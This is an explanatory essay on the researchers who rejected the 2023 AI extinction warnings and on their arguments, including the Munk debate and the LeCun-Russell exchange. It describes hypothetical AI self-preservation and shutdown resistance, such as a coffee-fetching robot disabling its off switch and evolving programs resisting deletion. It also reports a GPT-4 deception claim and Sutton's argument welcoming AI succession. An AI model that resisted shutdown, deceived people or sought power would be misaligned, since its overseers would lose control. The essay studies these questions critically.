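# AI researchers who rejected the 2023 extinction warnings: their arguments and their weight as evidence

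## The 2023 warnings and the researchers who rejected them

In the spring of 2023, several of the most respected scientists in artificial intelligence (AI) warned publicly that the technology might one day cause human extinction. The best known were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for work that underlies modern AI. LeCun flatly disagreed with them, as did other prominent researchers. Some of these researchers thought the danger was imaginary, while others thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from damage AI was already doing. In 2025 Richard Sutton, a more recent winner of the award, also sided with the sceptics.

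An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so a disaster can kill millions of people without being existential. The immediate cause of the alarm was the large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns to predict text by training on vast amounts of writing, and can then answer questions, draft essays or write computer code. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an LLM, in November 2022, and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

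Much of the worry was about what would come after GPT-4, especially human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance at a wide variety of tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale dangers from technology, set a stricter standard in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which required systems that can compete with humanity's best at almost any task. A machine could meet Roose's definition and fall far short of the institute's, so two experts may give different dates for human-level AI while expecting much the same machines.

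### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The institute began the sequence with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and published about a week later. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. AI research in general could continue, as could the use of existing products.

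The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio and with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. They asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization" and build minds that might eventually replace us, and they also raised more ordinary questions about propaganda and lost jobs. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Bengio signed it on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, his research institute. On the same day, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The tally kept by the institute that wrote the letter eventually passed 31,000.

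The early lists of signatories are not fully reliable, because the letter spread on social media before the institute was ready to check signatures, and pranksters added false names. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* named three of the false signatories, who were OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and LeCun, who was briefly listed as a supporter of the warnings and later became their best-known opponent. The institute admitted that some names had been added "incorrectly and maliciously", and it tightened its checks. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reported that by 31 March four researchers whose work the letter cited in support had voiced concern about it.

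Hinton had signed neither that letter nor a second one that spring, in which 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, warned of AI's risks. According to the New York Times report *“The Godfather of A.I.” Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, reposted on bobmorris.biz, he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit his job. On 1 May, at the age of 75, he confirmed that he had resigned from Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade. The Daily Times quoted him as saying that he wanted to speak freely about the risks and had no wish to attack Google in particular.

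Hinton warned about both the misuse of AI and the machines themselves. In his New York Times interview, summarised by Fortune (2023), he said he regretted his life's work because he could not see how to keep "bad actors" from exploiting it. He had also changed his mind about how the machines compared with people. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, Hamilton (2023) reported Hinton's comparison of the human brain, which has some 100 trillion connections, with the technology under ChatGPT, which has at most a trillion. Hinton said that GPT-4 nevertheless knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He suggested that such systems might have a better learning method than the brain's, and added that copies of a system can share what they have learned almost instantly, which people cannot do. He had long expected machines to overtake humans in 30 to 50 years,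 but by the end of May he was saying that it might take only five, according to remarks quoted in the computer-science blog post *Human Extinction?* (2023).

Bengio's public position that month was close to Hinton's but differed in emphasis. An Associated Press report of 3 May, carried by Fortune, described him as "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but more optimistic by temperament. His stated main concern was the use of chatbots to spread disinformation, carry out cyberattacks and undermine democracy. None of these amounts to extinction, but four weeks later he signed a statement that used the word.

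The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. The statement is a single sentence, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people signed it at the outset. The Center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, so its list is better evidence of who believed what than the lists on the first versions of the pause letter.

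Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately brief. He wanted experts who disagreed about the particular dangers or the remedies to be able to sign the same thing, and he thought a menu of 30 proposals would have diluted the message. This made the statement vague. It gives no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen, so a researcher who put the chance at one in a hundred could honestly sign it, and so could one who thought disaster the most likely outcome. The headline of the accompanying Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger claim. It described the risk as being "on Scale with Nuclear War", which suggests that the two dangers are equally large, while the statement says only that both deserve priority.

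The first two signers were Hinton and Bengio, whom the press release described as the two most cited computer scientists in the world. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signers included Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig, Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT, and David Silver, a creator of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. No leader of Meta, Facebook's parent company and LeCun's employer, had signed. Roose remarked that it was strange for industry leaders to call for tighter rules on a technology that many of them were racing to build.

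The 2023 warnings are the pause letter, this one-sentence statement, and the public comments of Hinton and Bengio. The warners are the researchers who said that year that AI might cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The sceptics are prominent researchers who publicly rejected that claim or the priority the warners gave it, for whatever reason.

### Why the names mattered

The extinction statement gave the public no reasoning, so its force for an outsider depended on who had signed it. Its organisers said that one purpose was to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts" who took the gravest risks seriously, and the press release consisted largely of credentials.

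It is reasonable for the public to rely on expert opinion here. Whether anyone can build a machine that outperforms people at most things, and how such a machine would behave, are partly technical questions that a legislator or a newspaper reader cannot settle alone. *TURING AWARD WINNER Richard S. Sutton in Conversation with Cam Linke* (Sutton and Linke, 2025) takes its subtitle from Sutton's remark that "there are no authorities in science". That is a good rule for people who can check one another's work, but most of the public cannot, and the opinions of those who can are most of the evidence they have. But anyone who is alarmed because Hinton and Bengio are must also take some account of LeCun, who won the same prize for the same body of work. The Future of Life Institute itself conceded in its FAQs that human-level AI was "a polarizing issue even for scientists who work on AI every day".

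### The sceptics

The prize is the Turing Award, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives each year and which people often call the Nobel Prize of computing. ACM (2019) gave Bengio, Hinton and LeCun the 2018 award for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks a critical part of computing. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. LeCun began arguing for the approach in the 1980s, when most of his colleagues thought it hopeless, and he built early networks that could read handwritten digits. In 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he called existential fears about AI "preposterous". He has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which, according to Fortune (2025), aims to build systems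 that learn by observing and acting in the physical world.

Sutton shared the 2024 award with Andrew Barto, his former doctoral supervisor. ACM (2025) credited them with laying the foundations of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gradually learns to favour those that earn more reward. AlphaGo learned this way, and OpenAI used a form of the technique to shape ChatGPT's answers to human preferences. Sutton also worked at DeepMind from 2017 to 2023, so he knows a leading laboratory from the inside. On winning the prize, he said that "the doomers are out of line" (BetaKit, *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*), and that September he told a conference in Shanghai much the same (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025). Barto, however, had signed the extinction statement. The 2018 laureates therefore split two to one in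 favour of the warning, and the 2024 laureates split evenly.

Joseph Sifakis is harder to classify because his prize was for work outside machine learning, but he has spent the past decade or so on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. He shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, a way of proving that a computer system will behave as its designers intend. Testing covers only some of the situations a system may meet, whereas model checking exhaustively examines the possible behaviour of a mathematical model of the system. In Decoded's podcast interview *The Man Who Proved Systems Could Be Trusted*, he recalls that Intel invested heavily in the method after a fault in its first Pentium processor in 1994, and that makers of other critical systems followed.

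*Right Way to AI* (Science and Technology Daily, 2025) reports that Sifakis regards talk of machines dominating humanity as baseless, but also that he defends the call for a six-month pause. The Center for AI Safety lists him among the signers of the extinction statement. He probably signed after the press release of 30 May, which named three Turing laureates but not him. Commentators can easily group him with LeCun because he rejects the idea of a machine takeover, but he does not reject the appeal for caution, so his views support the sceptics only in part, at best.

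The other leading machine-learning researchers who dissented have not won a Turing Award, but several did work on which today's systems depend. Andrew Ng, of Stanford University, founded the Google Brain research team, later served as chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, and has taught machine learning to millions of people through online courses. A week after the extinction statement, he replied with a public letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, worked under Bengio in Montreal, where he, Bengio and Dzmitry Bahdanau wrote the 2014 paper that brought "attention" into machine translation. Attention is a mechanism by which a network learns which words in a passage bear on one another, and it is the core of the transformer, the design behind nearly every LLM. Aidan Gomez, one of the transformer's inventors, complained in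 May 2023 that the extinction talk was "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. By then he ran Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton had invested.

Christopher Manning, also of Stanford, is one of the most influential researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and wrote textbooks that much of the field learned from. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, comes from a different tradition. She built Copycat, a program that solved analogy puzzles, with Douglas Hofstadter, and has spent much of her career studying what it would take for a machine to understand a concept. Her expertise is more in interpreting an AI system's performance than in building a larger system.

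The ethics-oriented critics had been warning about language models before most of the people who issued the 2023 extinction warnings. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist known for showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She co-led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell). In late 2020 they were working with Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, on a paper about the dangers of ever larger language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Google forced Gebru out that year and Margaret Mitchell soon afterwards. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

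Their paper was the first work cited in the pause letter's footnotes. Its named authors replied on 31 March (summarised in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*), objecting to the letter's emphasis on hypothetical powerful minds. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for showing that supposedly anonymous data can be traced back to individuals, criticised the letter in the same week. Bender answered the extinction statement within a day. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 30 May, quoted her comparing the signers to people who shout about a monster so that nobody will look at what they are doing.

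## What each of the sceptics denied

In interviews, Hinton and Bengio supplied most of the argument that the extinction statement left out. Bengio gave a short version in June 2023 to The Hub, a Canadian news outlet, whose interviewer could not see why a machine would want to hurt people. Bengio replied that an agent with almost any goal has to survive to reach it, which gives it a reason to control its surroundings, including people. Engineers also find it very hard to tell a machine exactly what they intend. Bengio did not know whether machines smarter than people were three or thirty years away, but he thought the work of protection had to start either way.

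Put together, the warning combines five claims:

1. AI will exceed human ability within decades.
2. Such AI could pursue ends of its own.
3. People would fail to prevent this, or to correct it in time.
4. The result could be human extinction, and that would be a grave loss.
5. The risk deserves priority now.

Anyone who rejects one of the five claims can reject the warning, so people who agree about little else can all reject it. Deliberate misuse doesn't fit this scheme exactly, because the second claim isn't needed if a terrorist gives a powerful system a murderous goal.

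People can also believe each claim to different degrees. Suppose somebody gives a 50 per cent chance to each of the first three claims and to the factual half of the fourth, assuming each time that the earlier ones hold. The chance of extinction is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent, which hardly anyone would call negligible. A sceptic who calls the risk negligible has to give at least one of the claims a very low probability.

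LeCun and Melanie Mitchell explained their reasons at length when The Hub interviewed them just before a public debate with Bengio. LeCun discussed his priorities again on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Ng wrote a series of letters to readers of The Batch, an AI newsletter, including *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* in October 2023 and *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* that December (Ng, 2023). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutton at length about his views in 2025 (Patel, *Richard Sutton*).

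| Sceptic | 1. Beyond human ability within decades | 2. Ends of its own | 3. People fail to prevent it | 4. Extinction, a grave loss | 5. Priority now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, to The Hub and the Lex Fridman Podcast | Accepts, without a date: "it can get smarter and smarter" | Denies: "no desire for domination whatsoever" | Denies: "we can build it to be safe" | Denies the danger: "I'm not worried" | Denies: concentrated power is "a much bigger danger" |
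| Melanie Mitchell, to The Hub | Denies for "any near future"; leaves the far future open | Denies of present systems: "They don't want anything" | Denies: society has "layers of complexity that protect us" | Denies: AI's harms do not "rise to the level of existential" | Denies: such talk "can really be harmful" |
| Ng, in *Existential Risk?*, The Batch and *AI Doomsday Scenarios* | Leaves open | Denies of present models: they "obey the law and avoid doing harm" | Leaves open for misuse, which "deserves more study" | Denies: "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction" | Denies: "overblown fears" |
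| Sutton, to Patel and BetaKit | Accepts: "We will reach superintelligence" | Accepts: "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" | Accepts: succession is "inevitable" | Leaves extinction open; denies that succession is a loss: "we should be proud" | Denies: "the concerns are overblown" |
| Sifakis, to Science and Technology Daily | Denies that it is close: AI is in its "infancy" | Denies for now: "neither the will nor the capacity to rule humans" | Partly accepts: "technology is outpacing regulation" | Denies domination; fears for "critical thinking" | Accepts a case for delay: "We need time to assess impacts" |

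Bender and Manning each made a narrower objection. Ng's June letter quoted Bender's list of AI's real harms, which includes discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers. Bender can hold that these should come first without having an opinion about superhuman machines. Manning, as Ng paraphrased him, thought that most people in the field were busy building useful software and believed they could mitigate the risks, which contradicts the third claim.

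Of the sceptics, Sifakis was the closest to the warners on policy. He told Science and Technology Daily that AI, for now, is "just machines that stop working when unplugged", but he also feared that people who let AI make their decisions would lose the ability to think for themselves. A society of such people might not want to unplug the machines.

### LeCun's safe machine and Mitchell's distant one

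LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He told The Hub that demanding a safe design today was like demanding safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had invented them. He denied that superintelligence would arrive suddenly. He expected engineers to begin with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), turn them off when necessary, and gradually make them smarter. He also denied that intelligence brings any urge to dominate. If a safe version proved impossible, he expected people to stop, as they had stopped work on nuclear-powered cars and on Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket.

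The nuclear examples support him less than he supposed. Nobody needed a nuclear-powered car because petrol cars worked well enough. But governments kept building nuclear weapons through the same decades, despite knowing the danger, because each feared what its rivals would do with them. Competition between AI companies looks more like the arms race than the car market. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had helped lead the campaign for a pause, told The Hub that commercial pressure had already overridden old advice to keep powerful systems off the internet and not to teach them to write code.

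LeCun also conceded that the LLMs of 2023 were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if scaling them up ever produced human-level intelligence, which he did not believe it would. His confidence came from a different design of his own, but he had not built it and acknowledged that "we don't know if it works". His denial of the third claim is therefore a forecast, and his record as an engineer gives it some weight. But a supporter of the warnings could accept nearly all of his premises and still want someone to check the design before relying on it.

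Mitchell did not propose a safe design and did not think she needed one. She told The Hub that language models learn passively from text, while people have bodies and intervene in the world from infancy, and much of what they learn that way never reaches Wikipedia. She also thought the press had oversold existing systems. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots, and lied to the worker. Mitchell found that GPT-4 could not hire anyone or even access the web. A person had typed everything in and suggested which hiring service to use. Her correction is a strong reason to doubt that GPT-4 was acting on its own initiative, but it has little bearing on what later systems would do.

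Another of her arguments did not depend on dates. The only scenario she found plausible was a malicious group using AI, and she expected such a group to fail because it would have to get past so many institutions and safeguards. Her scepticism also predates the publicity of 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) records that she debated Russell on a nearly identical question in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT.

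### Ng asks how it would happen

Ng objected that nobody had shown him a mechanism by which AI could cause extinction. In *Existential Risk?* he wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio, felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", and would talk to people who took the risk seriously and report back. He spoke to Hinton, and according to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, they discussed the need for AI researchers to reach a consensus, as climate scientists had. Hinton worried that as long as experts disagreed, other people could pick whichever opinion suited them. He wanted the field to settle questions such as whether chatbots understand what they are saying.

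Ng reported in The Batch's Halloween issue that the people he consulted had described two main routes to extinction. Somebody might use AI to make a bioweapon, or an AI system might wipe out humanity inadvertently, as humans have wiped out other species. Ng found these accounts "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that they amounted to saying it could happen, and that he could no more disprove this than he could prove that radio signals from Earth will not lead hostile aliens here.

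Asking for a mechanism is fair, because a danger that nobody can describe is very hard to estimate or reduce, but the demand can be too strict. A beginner playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without being able to name the moves. The comparison applies to AI only if the machine is much more capable than people and is in some sense working against them, which are the first two claims of the warning. Ng's complaint is strongest against anyone who assumes those claims without defending them.

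By December Ng had tested GPT-4, which can call functions (small programs that a user makes available to it). He gave it a pretend function that would start a global nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and pointed out that humans were the biggest cause of them. He tried numerous times with different wording, but the model never called the function and chose milder measures, such as a publicity campaign. He concluded that the chance of an AI accidentally killing everyone while pursuing an innocent but badly specified goal "seems vanishingly small".

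The test is evidence against a crude version of the fear, in which a machine follows its instructions literally and does not know that people would object. The result is not a point of disagreement between Ng and Bengio, who told The Hub that he did not consider GPT-4 dangerous by itself. He was worried about its successors, and about goals that a system might acquire without anyone typing them in.

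Ng took misuse more seriously. He argued from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing about how much a faster part can speed up the whole. If one step takes 10 per cent of the effort behind a bioweapon attack, a tool that makes that step instantaneous still leaves 90 per cent of the work. This calculation suits an attacker who could complete every step and wants to save time, but it fits badly when a single step would defeat the attacker, because help with that step may turn certain failure into possible success. Ng partly allowed for this by suggesting that AI might be dangerous if it revealed specialised procedures that were not publicly known. He proposed keeping such material out of training data and requiring companies that manufacture organisms to screen their customers.

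In a later letter, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), which a blog reposted that December, he still described takeover scenarios as based less on science than on science fiction. He kept his promise to ask around and found a risk he thought worth studying, though not the one that had most alarmed Bengio.

### Sutton expects a successor

Sutton accepts much of what the other sceptics reject. He told BetaKit in 2025 that the chance of human-like AI was one in four by 2030 and even by 2040, although he did not expect LLMs to lead there. To Patel he gave a four-step argument that AI will succeed humanity:

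1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to digital minds, or to humans augmented by them, is inevitable. The last step of his argument is much the same as Bengio's worry, and LeCun flatly denies it. The argument also falls short of showing that succession is inevitable. Countries without a common government have sometimes agreed to give up a technology, as with the 1970s ban on biological weapons, which Tegmark cited to The Hub. Succession also doesn't have to mean extinction, since a world run by augmented humans would still include our descendants.

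Sutton differs from the others on whether any of this would be bad, and he encouraged people to think positively about it. He said that humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that success would be a triumph. He placed it among four great stages of the universe: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things now produce minds by design. He thought people could choose to regard those minds as their offspring or to be horrified by them.

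Patel agreed with all four steps but objected to Sutton's cheerfulness about them. He said that if people knew the next generation would be Nazis, they would not be comfortable handing them power just because they were human. He added that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have been wise to ask what kind of revolution was on offer. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the future anyway, that humanity's record is poor, and that we should not feel entitled to have things our way because we were here first. He did agree that any change should be voluntary.

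That last concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If machines are bound to gain power whatever people prefer, nobody can promise that the transfer will be voluntary. Sutton also granted that some outcomes are bad, and those are the ones the people issuing the warnings want to avoid. Someone who believed his forecast but cared more about human control than he does would have reason for alarm. His disagreement with Hinton and Bengio is partly about values, and winning a Turing Award doesn't give anyone special authority on those.

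### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Mitchell debated Bengio and Tegmark at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. They opposed the motion, which *Munk Dialogue on AI* (Munk Debates, 2023) gives as "be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Rudyard Griffiths, who had conducted The Hub's interviews, moderated.

Tegmark opened with the growing destructive power of technology, from rocks to nuclear bombs. According to *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Video Highlight's automatic summary of the recording, he granted that engineers can make weaker technologies safe by trial and error, but argued that they might not get a second try with a superhuman machine. He described three ways disaster could happen. A system might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, a malicious person might direct an obedient one, or companies and governments might hand over so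 many decisions to stay competitive that people lost control without a fight. Bengio added that the brain is itself a machine, so there is no scientific reason engineers could not match it, and repeated Hinton's point about how fast machines share what they learn.

LeCun answered with a design he had not yet built, which he called objective-driven AI. Engineers would give such a system objectives, safety constraints on how it may pursue them, and something like empathy. He wanted the systems to be open to public inspection, like Wikipedia. Mitchell disputed the scenarios themselves. She argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand that a request to fix the climate was not a request to kill everyone, and that terrorists could already find instructions for weapons online. She compared restricting AI because of speculation to halting vaccination because of unfounded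 fears, and recalled that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had also wrongly predicted superintelligent machines.

Tegmark's side replied that a highly intelligent machine could understand what people want without caring about it. They argued that a more intelligent Hitler would have done more harm, and that greater intelligence would not have made humans kinder to mammoths. This answers Mitchell's point about misunderstood requests, but not her doubt that anyone was close to building such a machine. Bengio argued that LeCun's own proposal for a safety design implied that there was a danger for it to remove. LeCun could accept that and still expect the design to work, so they disagreed partly over whether a problem that engineers will probably solve counts as a threat.

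The motion also did not say how large a chance counts as a threat. *Munk Debate on AI*, a set of notes on the event, quotes Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun as calling it "negligible". Both statements could be true. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), a forum post by a declared supporter of the motion, gives the fullest account of the numbers. Von Wendt reported that Tegmark put the risk above 10 per cent, that LeCun likened it to the risk of an asteroid wiping us out, and that Mitchell declined to give a figure. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million. LeCun expected superhuman AI, so to put the risk anywhere near that number he had to be almost certain that people would keep it safe.

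Von Wendt first wrote that Bengio estimated existential risk at 10 to 50 per cent, but Bengio corrected him in the comments. The range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among reinforcement-learning researchers at a workshop.

At the start, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting application failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands. He could see no clear majority, so he provisionally called the debate a draw and promised everyone a ballot by email. An early count was 61 to 39 for the motion. The final tally, which a commenter added to von Wendt's post, was 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners because support for the motion had fallen three points.

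The swing is too small to mean much. Nobody reported how many people returned the emailed ballot, and those who voted may have differed from those who did not. The three-point swing is also a net figure, so many more people may have switched in opposite directions than the 3 per cent who Munk Debates (2023) said had changed their opinions. The audience had chosen to buy tickets, so its two-to-one majority does not show what the public thought, let alone what researchers thought.

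A yes-or-no vote also could not record people's reasons. Bengio feared that AI would endanger humanity's survival. Mitchell and LeCun wanted the same vote as each other for different reasons. Mitchell doubted that the danger existed and thought the machines in question too remote to worry about, while LeCun expected such machines but was in effect confident that people would find a way to avoid the danger. Ng could have voted with them because nobody had shown him how AI would cause extinction. Sutton would have been the hardest to place, since he expects the machines to take over and does not regard that as a threat.

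## The argument that intelligence does not bring a will to dominate

LeCun's usual example of an intelligent creature with no interest in power is the orangutan. He told The Hub that humans, baboons and chimpanzees want to dominate one another because they evolved in hierarchical groups. Orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and LeCun said they have no desire to dominate anybody. He expected engineers to build obedient machines that also lacked this desire.

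The example helps separate three things that people often confuse when discussing dangerous AI. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task. Agency is a system's pursuit of goals over time through actions it chooses itself. A drive to dominate is a desire for power over others for its own sake. A program that finds the shortest route across a city has capability but hardly any agency. A chimpanzee has all three. An orangutan has capability and agency, since it looks for fruit, builds nests and flees from danger, but it lacks the drive to dominate.

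So a capable agent need not want power over others, but it may still be dangerous to anyone in its way. Wild orangutans are threatened because people clear the forests they live in, and hardly any of those people want to dominate orangutans. Tegmark made a similar point to The Hub, saying that humans have usually caused extinctions as a by-product of something else, such as cutting down rainforest to make money.

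### Zador and LeCun's case

LeCun first set out the argument at length with the neuroscientist Tony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. They wrote that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do". They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argued that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built the urge to survive into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems had not been through natural selection, so they had not needed to evolve a survival instinct, and people could give them whatever goals they liked.

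Together with what LeCun has added since, the argument has four premises:

1. The drive to dominate is a product of evolution in certain social animals.
2. A machine has only the objectives that people build into it.
3. People will build machines to obey, and will make them safe step by step, as engineers made turbojets safe.
4. If a kind of machine proves unsafe, people will not build it.

If all four are true, machines could become much smarter than people without accidentally threatening humanity. Zador and LeCun acknowledged that deliberate misuse would remain possible. They thought people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons, but that the robots would stay under human command even in the worst case, so "we will have only ourselves to blame". LeCun later told The Hub that well-meaning people were more numerous and better funded than malicious ones, and would therefore have more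 powerful AI.

The zoology is sound but limited. Zador and LeCun acknowledged that male orangutans sometimes fight over females and that male elephants fight for dominance, while female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. They concluded that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and added that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

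But software could evolve too. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes a warning from the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think that "evolvable AI" could be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. If programs copied themselves with small variations, the variants that people found hardest to delete would become the most common, even if nobody had wanted that property. This is a reason not to let AI systems reproduce in this way, but it does not refute LeCun's premise about systems that engineers design and keep under their control.

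The objective-driven AI that LeCun described at the Munk Debate would depend on a world model, a component that predicts how an action would change the system's surroundings. The system would predict the results of many possible sequences of actions, score each result against its objectives and safety constraints, and carry out the sequence with the best score. An LLM, by contrast, produces its answer a piece at a time, and nothing in its basic design checks the whole plan against a separate list of constraints before the system acts.

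Nam (2026) reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, was still developing its world models in October 2026. Nobody yet knows whether the safety constraints would hold in a machine of human-level ability. The design would also be a goal-seeking machine, which is awkward for someone who wants to dismiss the danger of such machines. It would search for the actions that best met its objectives, and the best-known reply to LeCun concerns the actions such a search would find.

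### The robot that fetches coffee

Bengio's point that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and gain resources or control is called instrumental convergence. Survival and resources are instrumental because the agent values them as means to something else, and convergent because agents with very different goals would all find them useful. The thesis does not assume a drive to dominate, so arguing that machines will lack that drive does not refute it.

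Russell put the thesis to LeCun in autumn 2019, when LeCun posted the *Terminator* article on Facebook and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. The Next Web (2019) had covered the argument by 10 October, and a reader preserved the text as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person first. Russell said the best plan for fetching the coffee then necessarily includes pressing the button.

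Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the person has a probability *p* of switching the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero, however small. The calculation includes no term for hatred, ambition or a fear of death. Russell called this a mathematical observation, and he was right within the model he described.

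Zador objected to the model because a real robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots that people had built to protect them. If *r* is the chance that retaliation stops the robot, pressing the button is worth 1 − *r*, which is better than not pressing it only when *r* is smaller than *p*. A weak robot among watchful people would therefore not press the button. But *r* presumably falls as the robot becomes more capable, so Zador's objection is weakest for the very powerful machines that the argument concerns. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he was also trying to avoid a machine that nobody can switch off.

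LeCun offered five replies of his own:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and its owner can turn it off.
- Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards.
- Competent builders would include a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved.
- Even a super-intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a person.
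- A second machine designed solely to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The reply about turning the robot off works for the coffee task, but many useful tasks have no natural end. A commenter named Elliot Olds had already given the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. There is always more money to make, so that AI would never run out of reasons to keep running.

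LeCun's most important answer is safeguards. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people but which nobody would be foolish enough to build. In the arithmetic above, a safeguard is a penalty *h* for harming the person. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − *h*, and the robot refrains as long as *h* is bigger than *p*. This solves the problem as stated, but the robot might still lock the door, hide the switch or lie to the person, because none of these triggers a penalty for bodily harm. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such exceptions for anyone to write them all into an objective. Francesca Rossi, who was more hopeful than Russell, still called aligning machines with human values "a research challenge".

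LeCun thought that people already had long experience of shaping behaviour, since they teach children how to behave and use laws to restrain adults, companies and governments. He argued that this should be easier with machines, because their makers can change their objectives directly. Russell answered that nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they pursued profit, foresaw global warming decades ago, and outmanoeuvred the rest of the human race.

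They also disagreed about Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a measure of success. He meant this as an example of people noticing bad side effects and correcting them. Russell took it as proof of his case, since a very capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right, because the episode counts against LeCun's claim that only fools would choose a bad objective but supports his claim that people repair their mistakes.

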